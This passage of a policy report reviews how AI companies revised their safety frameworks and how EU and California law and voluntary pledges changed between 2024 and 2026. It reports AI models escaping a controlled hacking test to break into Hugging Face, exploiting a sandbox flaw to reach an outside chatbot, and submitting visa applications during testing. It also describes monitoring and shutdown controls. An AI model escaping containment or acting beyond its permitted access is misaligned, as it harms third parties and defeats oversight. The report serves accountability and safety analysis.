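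| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 (2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions (2025–2026) | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

The eight revisions with an account contained 392 material changes. Of these, 64% were silent by the strict measure and 30% by the lenient one.

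Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. Counting the 173 additions as changes too lowers that share to 48%.

A third calculation from Zhu's counts leaves out additions and is the most useful for judging whether a promise will survive the next revision. About 43% of the commitments in the earlier versions became weaker or disappeared from the framework, 14% became stronger, and the remaining 43% did not change materially. Additions matter for judging whether frameworks now demand less overall, but no tally can settle that question, because an added "may" counts as much as an added "must" and the loss of one promise to pause can outweigh a dozen new reporting duties. A third of all the additions also came from Meta's revision alone.

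Zhu counts a change that both strengthens and weakens a framework as a weakening, but this rule has little effect on the result. Without the 54 mixed changes, the share of weakenings falls from 75% to 70%. Leaving out Anthropic, which made the most changes, lowers the share to 67%.

Companies were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient measure, the shares were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. So companies left some weakenings out altogether, but more often they named the subject without admitting that they had loosened the rule.

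In its 2026 revision, Microsoft changed its promise to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve. Microsoft described this in its change log as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires a review at least every twelve months, so Microsoft relaxed its own rule to the legal minimum.

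Zhu doesn't claim that companies hid anything on purpose. The people who write a change log may just want to describe the new measures they worked on. The comparison also uses only 54 strengthenings, spread unevenly over eight revisions, with just two in OpenAI's.

### How far to trust the figures

Claude models did the first round of coding, three repeat rounds and a check on a sample. Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models' codes matched closely on which commitments had changed and in which direction, but often differed on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly.

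Those judgements affect the lenient rate much more than the strict rate. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate and the finding about weakening are therefore much more reliable than the lenient rate.

Another concern is that Anthropic makes Claude, and two of Anthropic's revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes in the pooled rates. The models do not seem biased in Anthropic's favor, since weakenings made up 82% and 93% of the changes to existing commitments in those two revisions.

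Nobody has measured other kinds of standard this way, so we cannot tell whether 64% is high. The payment card council's summary of version 4.0 was incomplete too. Safety frameworks may be no worse documented than other standards, though their publishers have more freedom to change them.

### Rivals, numbers and outside testers

OpenAI replaced the trial version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The revision added the exception for rivals' poorly protected releases. This exception covers systems with High or Critical abilities, the framework's two danger levels. OpenAI disclosed the change as item 11 in a 12-item change log, and Zhu counts it as an announced weakening.

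Two other leading developers made similar allowances within a year. Anthropic had already widened its exception for cases involving rivals in October 2024. In September 2025, Google DeepMind allowed itself, when deciding whether to deploy a model, to consider how much risk the model would add to the risk from competitors' models. By the end of 2025, one careless model release could have given all three companies grounds to relax their safety requirements.

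OpenAI's change log omits two other changes:

- The trial version promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" so that outsiders could test new models. In the new version, OpenAI decides whether to use outside evaluators.
- A new footnote provides that a model derived from one below the High level will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. This covers compressed copies, smaller models trained on the original's answers, and versions with further training.

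The footnote is reasonable for compressed copies, which are unlikely to be more dangerous than the original, but it is harder to defend for further training, which can make a model much better at a particular task.

When Google DeepMind dropped the "2x" figure from its threshold for AI that speeds up research, it also narrowed the definition. The old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, while the new one covers only a model that "has been used" that way. This change may matter more than the lost number, because a model can no longer cross the threshold until somebody has used it to speed up research. Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu found no explanation for dropping the figure.

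The company's next revision, in April 2026, strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six. By the strict measure, all six weakenings were silent, compared with two of the ten strengthenings.

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so it gave no reasons either. Its February 2025 draft included a promise of external red-teaming, in which outside specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. In August 2025, xAI replaced this with a weaker commitment that reduced the role of outsiders. In June 2026 it also removed a numerical limit. Until then, xAI's condition for deploying a model was that it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. That was a lax limit, but outsiders could at least run the test. The replacement is an unquantified promise to judge whether each risk is acceptable.

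Meta plainly disclosed its most important weakening in its change log. The rule for models that reach its "high" risk level went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The practical difference may be smaller than the wording suggests, because the old rule also required Meta to reduce the risk to a moderate level. The new rule requires "strong additional evidence" that the mitigations would withstand attack.

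A year earlier, Meta had changed its framework without changing the version number. By late March 2025, it had replaced the version 1.1 file with an edited one. The original covered models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models. The edited file dropped "match or", so it no longer covered models that only equalled the most advanced ones.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

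Most of the original commitments were not strong, so revisions to them matter less. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and the Canadian company Cohere lowest at 8%.

The researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculated that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so developers could do much better using practices that already exist.

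Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened "without clear justification". They warn that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the whole industry. Most companies also use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. Those parts never required much, so a later revision can't weaken them much. The scores date from 2025 and cover only written commitments, so they do not reflect the large 2026 revisions at Anthropic and Meta or what any company did in practice.

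The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, was harsher. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold, with some citing competitors. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

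The institute also found that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which fits Zhu's count of 173 additions. But the institute judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

The index is a set of expert opinions, and several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of stricter controls. Still, Zhu used a different method and reached a similar conclusion about the direction of change. Both used many of the same documents, so their agreement is good evidence only about what companies have promised. The index also does not show a uniform decline. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

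### OpenAI's stricter rules after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a controlled test of their hacking abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

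On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Its *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. OpenAI therefore slowed its work on Astra and stopped internal uses that did not meet stricter security rules, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

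This is one of the clearest cases of a voluntary framework constraining the company that wrote it. OpenAI did not have to revise the framework, because the relevant rule had been in force for more than a year. But the break-in only weeks earlier had also given OpenAI reasons for caution, so we cannot tell how much the framework alone would have slowed the company down.

The new measures went well beyond the existing text. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, set out several of them:

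- OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training based on trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller ones.
- It now required automated monitoring whenever models at or above a certain level of ability used tools in this kind of training or in tests.
- If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, it expected them to pause the activity.

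These measures were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a flaw in its isolated environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. These details come from the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If this was a top-priority alert, the response took far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set a month before. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, and added two more barriers to internet access. It has since built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

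On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, as in aviation or nuclear power. For now, OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and offers "initial guidelines" on what they should contain.

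The last major step was a system of reviews. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by OpenAI's staff and release to the public. As 日本時事新聞 explains, OpenAI has to review the model and its safeguards before moving the model to the next stage. If the evidence of safety is insufficient, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

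The review before staff use is particularly important because the model then leaves its isolated environment and can reach the internet and OpenAI's source code and internal messages. In July the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before such use became widespread. OpenAI later adopted much the same idea, though it attributes its stricter rules to the break-in.

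### What binds OpenAI

OpenAI's new rules differ in how firmly they bind the company and in where it wrote them down.

| Measure | Where OpenAI stated it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards while developing a Critical model | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A requirement of the framework |
| Pauses in training, August to October | Posts and reports | Decisions already carried out, with no duty to repeat them |
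| Monitoring of models that use tools | Post, 18 August | Required, but outside the framework |
| Safety cases | Post, 28 September | Guidelines |
| Reviews before staff use and release | Document, 18 November | A condition for moving on, but outside the framework |

Only the first measure was part of the framework when OpenAI acted. In August, the company promised to "evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together, and in September it was still working on a way to codify its practices on safety cases. Zhu's method compares only versions of a framework, so it would not count any of the measures announced in posts as a strengthening. A comparison of texts would therefore have found no change in this period, even though OpenAI's practice became stricter.

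Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, but the company's leaders make the final decision and can reject the group's advice. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power. A board committee oversees these decisions and may be able to stop a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's corporate structure, says the committee "supposedly" has this power.

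OpenAI announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it would let four organisations, including METR, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. It is unclear how many people inside OpenAI still work on the framework full-time. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

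In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says it includes practices that go beyond current law. If OpenAI leaves its monitoring and review rules out of both frameworks, it could later drop them without publishing a new version that anyone could compare with the old one.

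## AI rules in law and pledges arranged by governments

OpenAI could drop its new monitoring rules quietly because they are its own. A legal duty is harder to drop once it applies, because lawmakers have to change the law in public. The European Union and California now both regulate the most capable AI models, but drafters cut or narrowed several requirements before the rules were final, and the EU postponed others days before they were due to start. Governments have also arranged voluntary pledges, which carry no penalty for companies that break them.

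### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act describes these duties only briefly, so a Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025.

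Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the act, while others have to show it some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| Requirement | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every developer must assess | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; manipulation; automated AI research; large-scale discrimination | The first four only | The same four, plus a set process for finding others |
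| Outside evaluation before release | Independent expert testing, in general terms | Outside assessment of the model's risks, unless the model was safe enough to do without | Outside tests of the model, with two exceptions |

The third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers could consider if they wished. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act protested to the Commission that making such assessments voluntary was dangerous and undemocratic. The final text did not put discrimination back among the risks that every developer must assess, but it does require developers to look for further risks in a structured way and to consider fundamental rights when they do. This is stricter than the third draft, but looser than the first because a developer can go through the process and conclude that its model poses no large risk of discrimination.

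The final text kept the rule on outside evaluation but narrowed it. The third draft required outside assessment of risk as a whole, including tests of the model. The final text requires only the tests, so nobody outside the company has to judge whether the company's overall conclusion about risk is sound. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not appoint any. The second exception may matter a good deal while few organisations can do this work.

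Most of the evidence on who wanted these changes comes from statements that participants chose to release. CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, complained that the third draft still contained burdensome outside risk assessments. The companies also had a legal argument, since the act allows internal testing. After they objected, the text became closer to what they wanted, but it kept the requirement. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that model developers got workshops with the experts that other participants did not. This shows that developers had better access, but not which sentences changed because of it.

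### The Digital Omnibus

The AI Act also sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps control medical devices. Most of these requirements were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the act, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original August 2026 deadline.

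In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first, then proposed a delay that November, saying that European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards companies would use to comply. The companies' request and the late standards are both plausible explanations for the delay. Companies lacked the standards, but they had known their duties since 2024, and the EU could have let the duties that did not depend on the standards start on time.

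The delay resembles the payment card council's postponement of its ban on old encryption. The requirements stayed in the text, but job applicants rejected by AI systems had to wait another 16 months for the protection.

The same amendment made the act stricter in another way by banning "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban started to apply on 2 December 2026. Legislators added it to the Commission's proposal after an international scandal around the start of 2026, when users of X had the chatbot Grok undress people in photographs. Few businesses would openly defend such apps, whereas the high-risk duties would have cost thousands of ordinary companies money.

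### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill written by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Wiener also wrote.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk | Became disclosure |
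| Outside audit | Every year from 2026, with an edited report made public | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Became disclosure |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut a model down fully before training starts | None | Dropped |
| Cloud companies | Check the identity of customers who buy enough computing power to train a large model | None | Dropped |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one | Write, follow and publish one | Kept |
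| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Mostly weakened |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff | Protection for staff | Kept |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | Weakened |

SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, ten times the limit in SB 53. But those fines would have applied only to violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

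SB 53 also added duties for large developers, who must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally and may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because SB 1047 never took effect, Californians lost no existing protection when these clauses were dropped, and SB 53 adds to the protections they had before 2026.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. In July 2024, Anthropic sent a letter asking for changes. Wiener accepted several of them, dropping a planned state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote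 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The link between the request and the changes is unusually clear because the letter came first and Wiener credited the company.

The veto is harder to explain from the public record. Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Yet SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, and reserves its main duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature largely kept the feature he had criticised but removed the bar on release, the audits and the shutdown rule. A group of experts Newsom appointed after the veto had recommended disclosure, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation, so their report explains the direction of SB 53 better than the veto message does.

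Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the advocacy groups Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it. OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed the EU code or had a testing agreement with the federal government. A July 2025 version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement in its last round of amendments.

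### What the law requires when a company rewrites its framework

SB 53 requires developers to justify a "material modification" to a safety framework within thirty days. The EU code requires signatories to keep a changelog that explains how and why they updated the framework, with a version number and a date. They must also give an unredacted copy of the updated framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within five working days of confirming the update.

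| | California (SB 53) | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must explain | Why it made a material change | How and why it changed the framework |
| Who receives the explanation | The public | The AI Office |
| When | Within 30 days | Within five working days |
| Who can act | The state attorney general | The European Commission |

These rules would cover the most blatant unannounced changes. Meta replaced its framework file in March 2025 without changing the version number, and it could not lawfully do the same in California today if the edit was material. But the developer first decides what is material, and neither text requires a marked-up comparison of the old and new versions. A developer could justify a revision in two general paragraphs and leave out twenty smaller changes, and Zhu's figures for the 2026 revisions suggest that developers' accounts of their changes are still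 incomplete. EU signatories have to publish only a summary of their framework, and only where that helps to assess or reduce risk, so the public may never see the fuller changelog.

Both duties also start after the company has decided, so outsiders get an explanation but no chance to object first. Ryan Greenblatt made this complaint about Anthropic's security revision in 2025.

SB 53 may also encourage developers to weaken their safety frameworks. A large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework, so each firm commitment creates a risk of a fine. That risk makes the commitments more credible while they last, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may" at the next revision. The law allows this as long as the company publishes a justification. Microsoft's decision to relax its review schedule to the legal minimum is consistent with this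 concern, but it is one small example, and developers were weakening their frameworks before the law existed.

Congress could still override California's rules. It has already tried to pre-empt state AI rules, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Governments collected promises from AI companies before they had any AI law to enforce. Seven companies made commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined by July 2024. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), companies promised internal and external red-teaming, drawing on independent experts, for all major public releases. They also promised to publish reports on new models and to protect model weights from theft.

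Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored the 16 companies on what they had disclosed about each of the eight commitments. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average for protecting model weights was only 17%. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, and companies that had signed early tended to score higher than those that signed late.

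These scores measure public evidence, so a company that protected its models well but didn't disclose how would have scored badly. That is a real possibility for protection against theft, since publishing details could help thieves. Secrecy is a poor excuse for low scores on promises that were meant to make information public.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists three outcomes for companies to achieve: managing the risks of their models, being accountable for doing so, and being open about their methods. Twenty companies eventually signed. They agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below the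 limits they had set.

Twelve signatories of the Seoul commitments had published safety frameworks by March 2026. That is a better record than most voluntary promises have, and the fixed deadline probably helped, because anyone could see who had missed it. The promise not to go ahead with a dangerous model has held up less well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all since allowed themselves to take rivals' conduct into account. They could do this without withdrawing from the commitments, because each company sets its own limits and can change them.

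### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and with several AI executives calling for slower development, President Trump met company leaders at the White House on 29 September 2026. He signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and with OpenAI's president. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers. Each company has to:

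- monitor its models' abilities and alignment in training and use, and make sure they do not hack other systems
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports

All six companies except xAI had already promised in 2023 to allow outside testing, in which red-teamers attack a model. The new promise adds audits, which examine whether a company's safeguards are running. Such an audit might have found the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers sooner.

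The audit's weak point is that the auditor checks whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If the company plans to monitor a tenth of its training runs and does so, the auditor can report success. Vendors had the same freedom under the Common Criteria because they wrote their own security targets, and they too chose and paid the laboratory. The audit results go to the board, and the four layers do not include publication.

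| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Joint Commitment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 20 | 6 |
| Outside checks | Experts attack models before major releases | Companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | An auditor assesses the company's controls |
| What the public gets | Reports on new models | A safety framework | Nothing specified in the four layers |
| Deadline | None for most promises | February 2025 for the framework | None at first; December 2026 and January 2027 added later |
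| Penalty | None | None | None |

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, and that audits and internal controls already appear in draft state and federal rules. California's legislature had removed compulsory audits from SB 53 a year earlier. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill that would have required audits by law, but have now accepted voluntary audits without a public report.

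In early December the companies agreed on dates with the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire the outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
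| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

The dates make the accord stronger because outsiders can now see whether a company has hired an auditor on time. But a company must hire the auditor a month before it must have any standards to audit against, and it has no deadline for finishing the work. The last item only commits a company to "aim" for a meeting. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding, while Stan calls the pledges voluntary. "Voluntary" is more accurate because, as LaCasse also acknowledges, nobody has announced any penalty for missing a date.

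Supporters see the accord as a first step. It includes the line "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start". A less generous reading is that companies signed to head off a law. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposes and Congress is deadlocked on. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. Both readings fit what has happened so far, and a bill that copied the four layers would be the first evidence to distinguish them.

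Older laws may constrain companies more than the accord does. A class action accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law when its models attacked Hugging Face. The claim does not depend on a pledge or an AI statute, but a court has to accept that a company is responsible for what its models did on their own.

### Testing by governments before release

The White House has also worked on a voluntary system for vetting powerful models before release, under an executive order of 2 June 2026. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the rules, which only a select group of companies would know. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release them.

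Some secrecy is reasonable here, because developers could easily train models to answer a published list of test questions. But if the framework is secret and officials later drop a test or let a company release a model sooner, nobody outside will have an old version to compare with the new one.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, often before release, because developers let it, so the arrangement can easily change. The Trump administration asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to stop giving the institute new models before release, but has since withdrawn the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October that Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented, and it is unclear how many models the institute missed.

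Neither step required anyone to edit a standard. A government's request cast doubt on an outside check that companies had presented as part of their safety work, and the doubt lasted until the same government reversed its position. A legal right to test would have protected the tests better from such a request, though a government determined to block them could still have tried to change the law.

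The administration was also becoming stricter in other ways that month. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force took its first action after an Anthropic model that was being tested submitted visa applications. On 9 October the task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest pledge is also the least specific. King Charles brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, ran confidential talks afterwards. The talks produced ten principles, published on 4 December. They call for AI that serves people and the environment, for benefits and burdens to be shared fairly, and for humans to stay responsible for the most consequential decisions, according to the foundation and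 The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). LaCasse quotes a promise that models will be "safe, honest and transparent by design".

It is unclear who has promised what under the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers only to participants who contributed, and adds that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

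Under ISO and IEC drafting rules, "safe by design" would be too vague to count as a requirement, so a company will never need to weaken it. John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers would have to put them into practice by settling who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, and by testing and monitoring systems as they change. The Joint Commitment addresses some of this work, and four of the companies that LaCasse names as supporters of the principles must hire their auditors by the end of the month.
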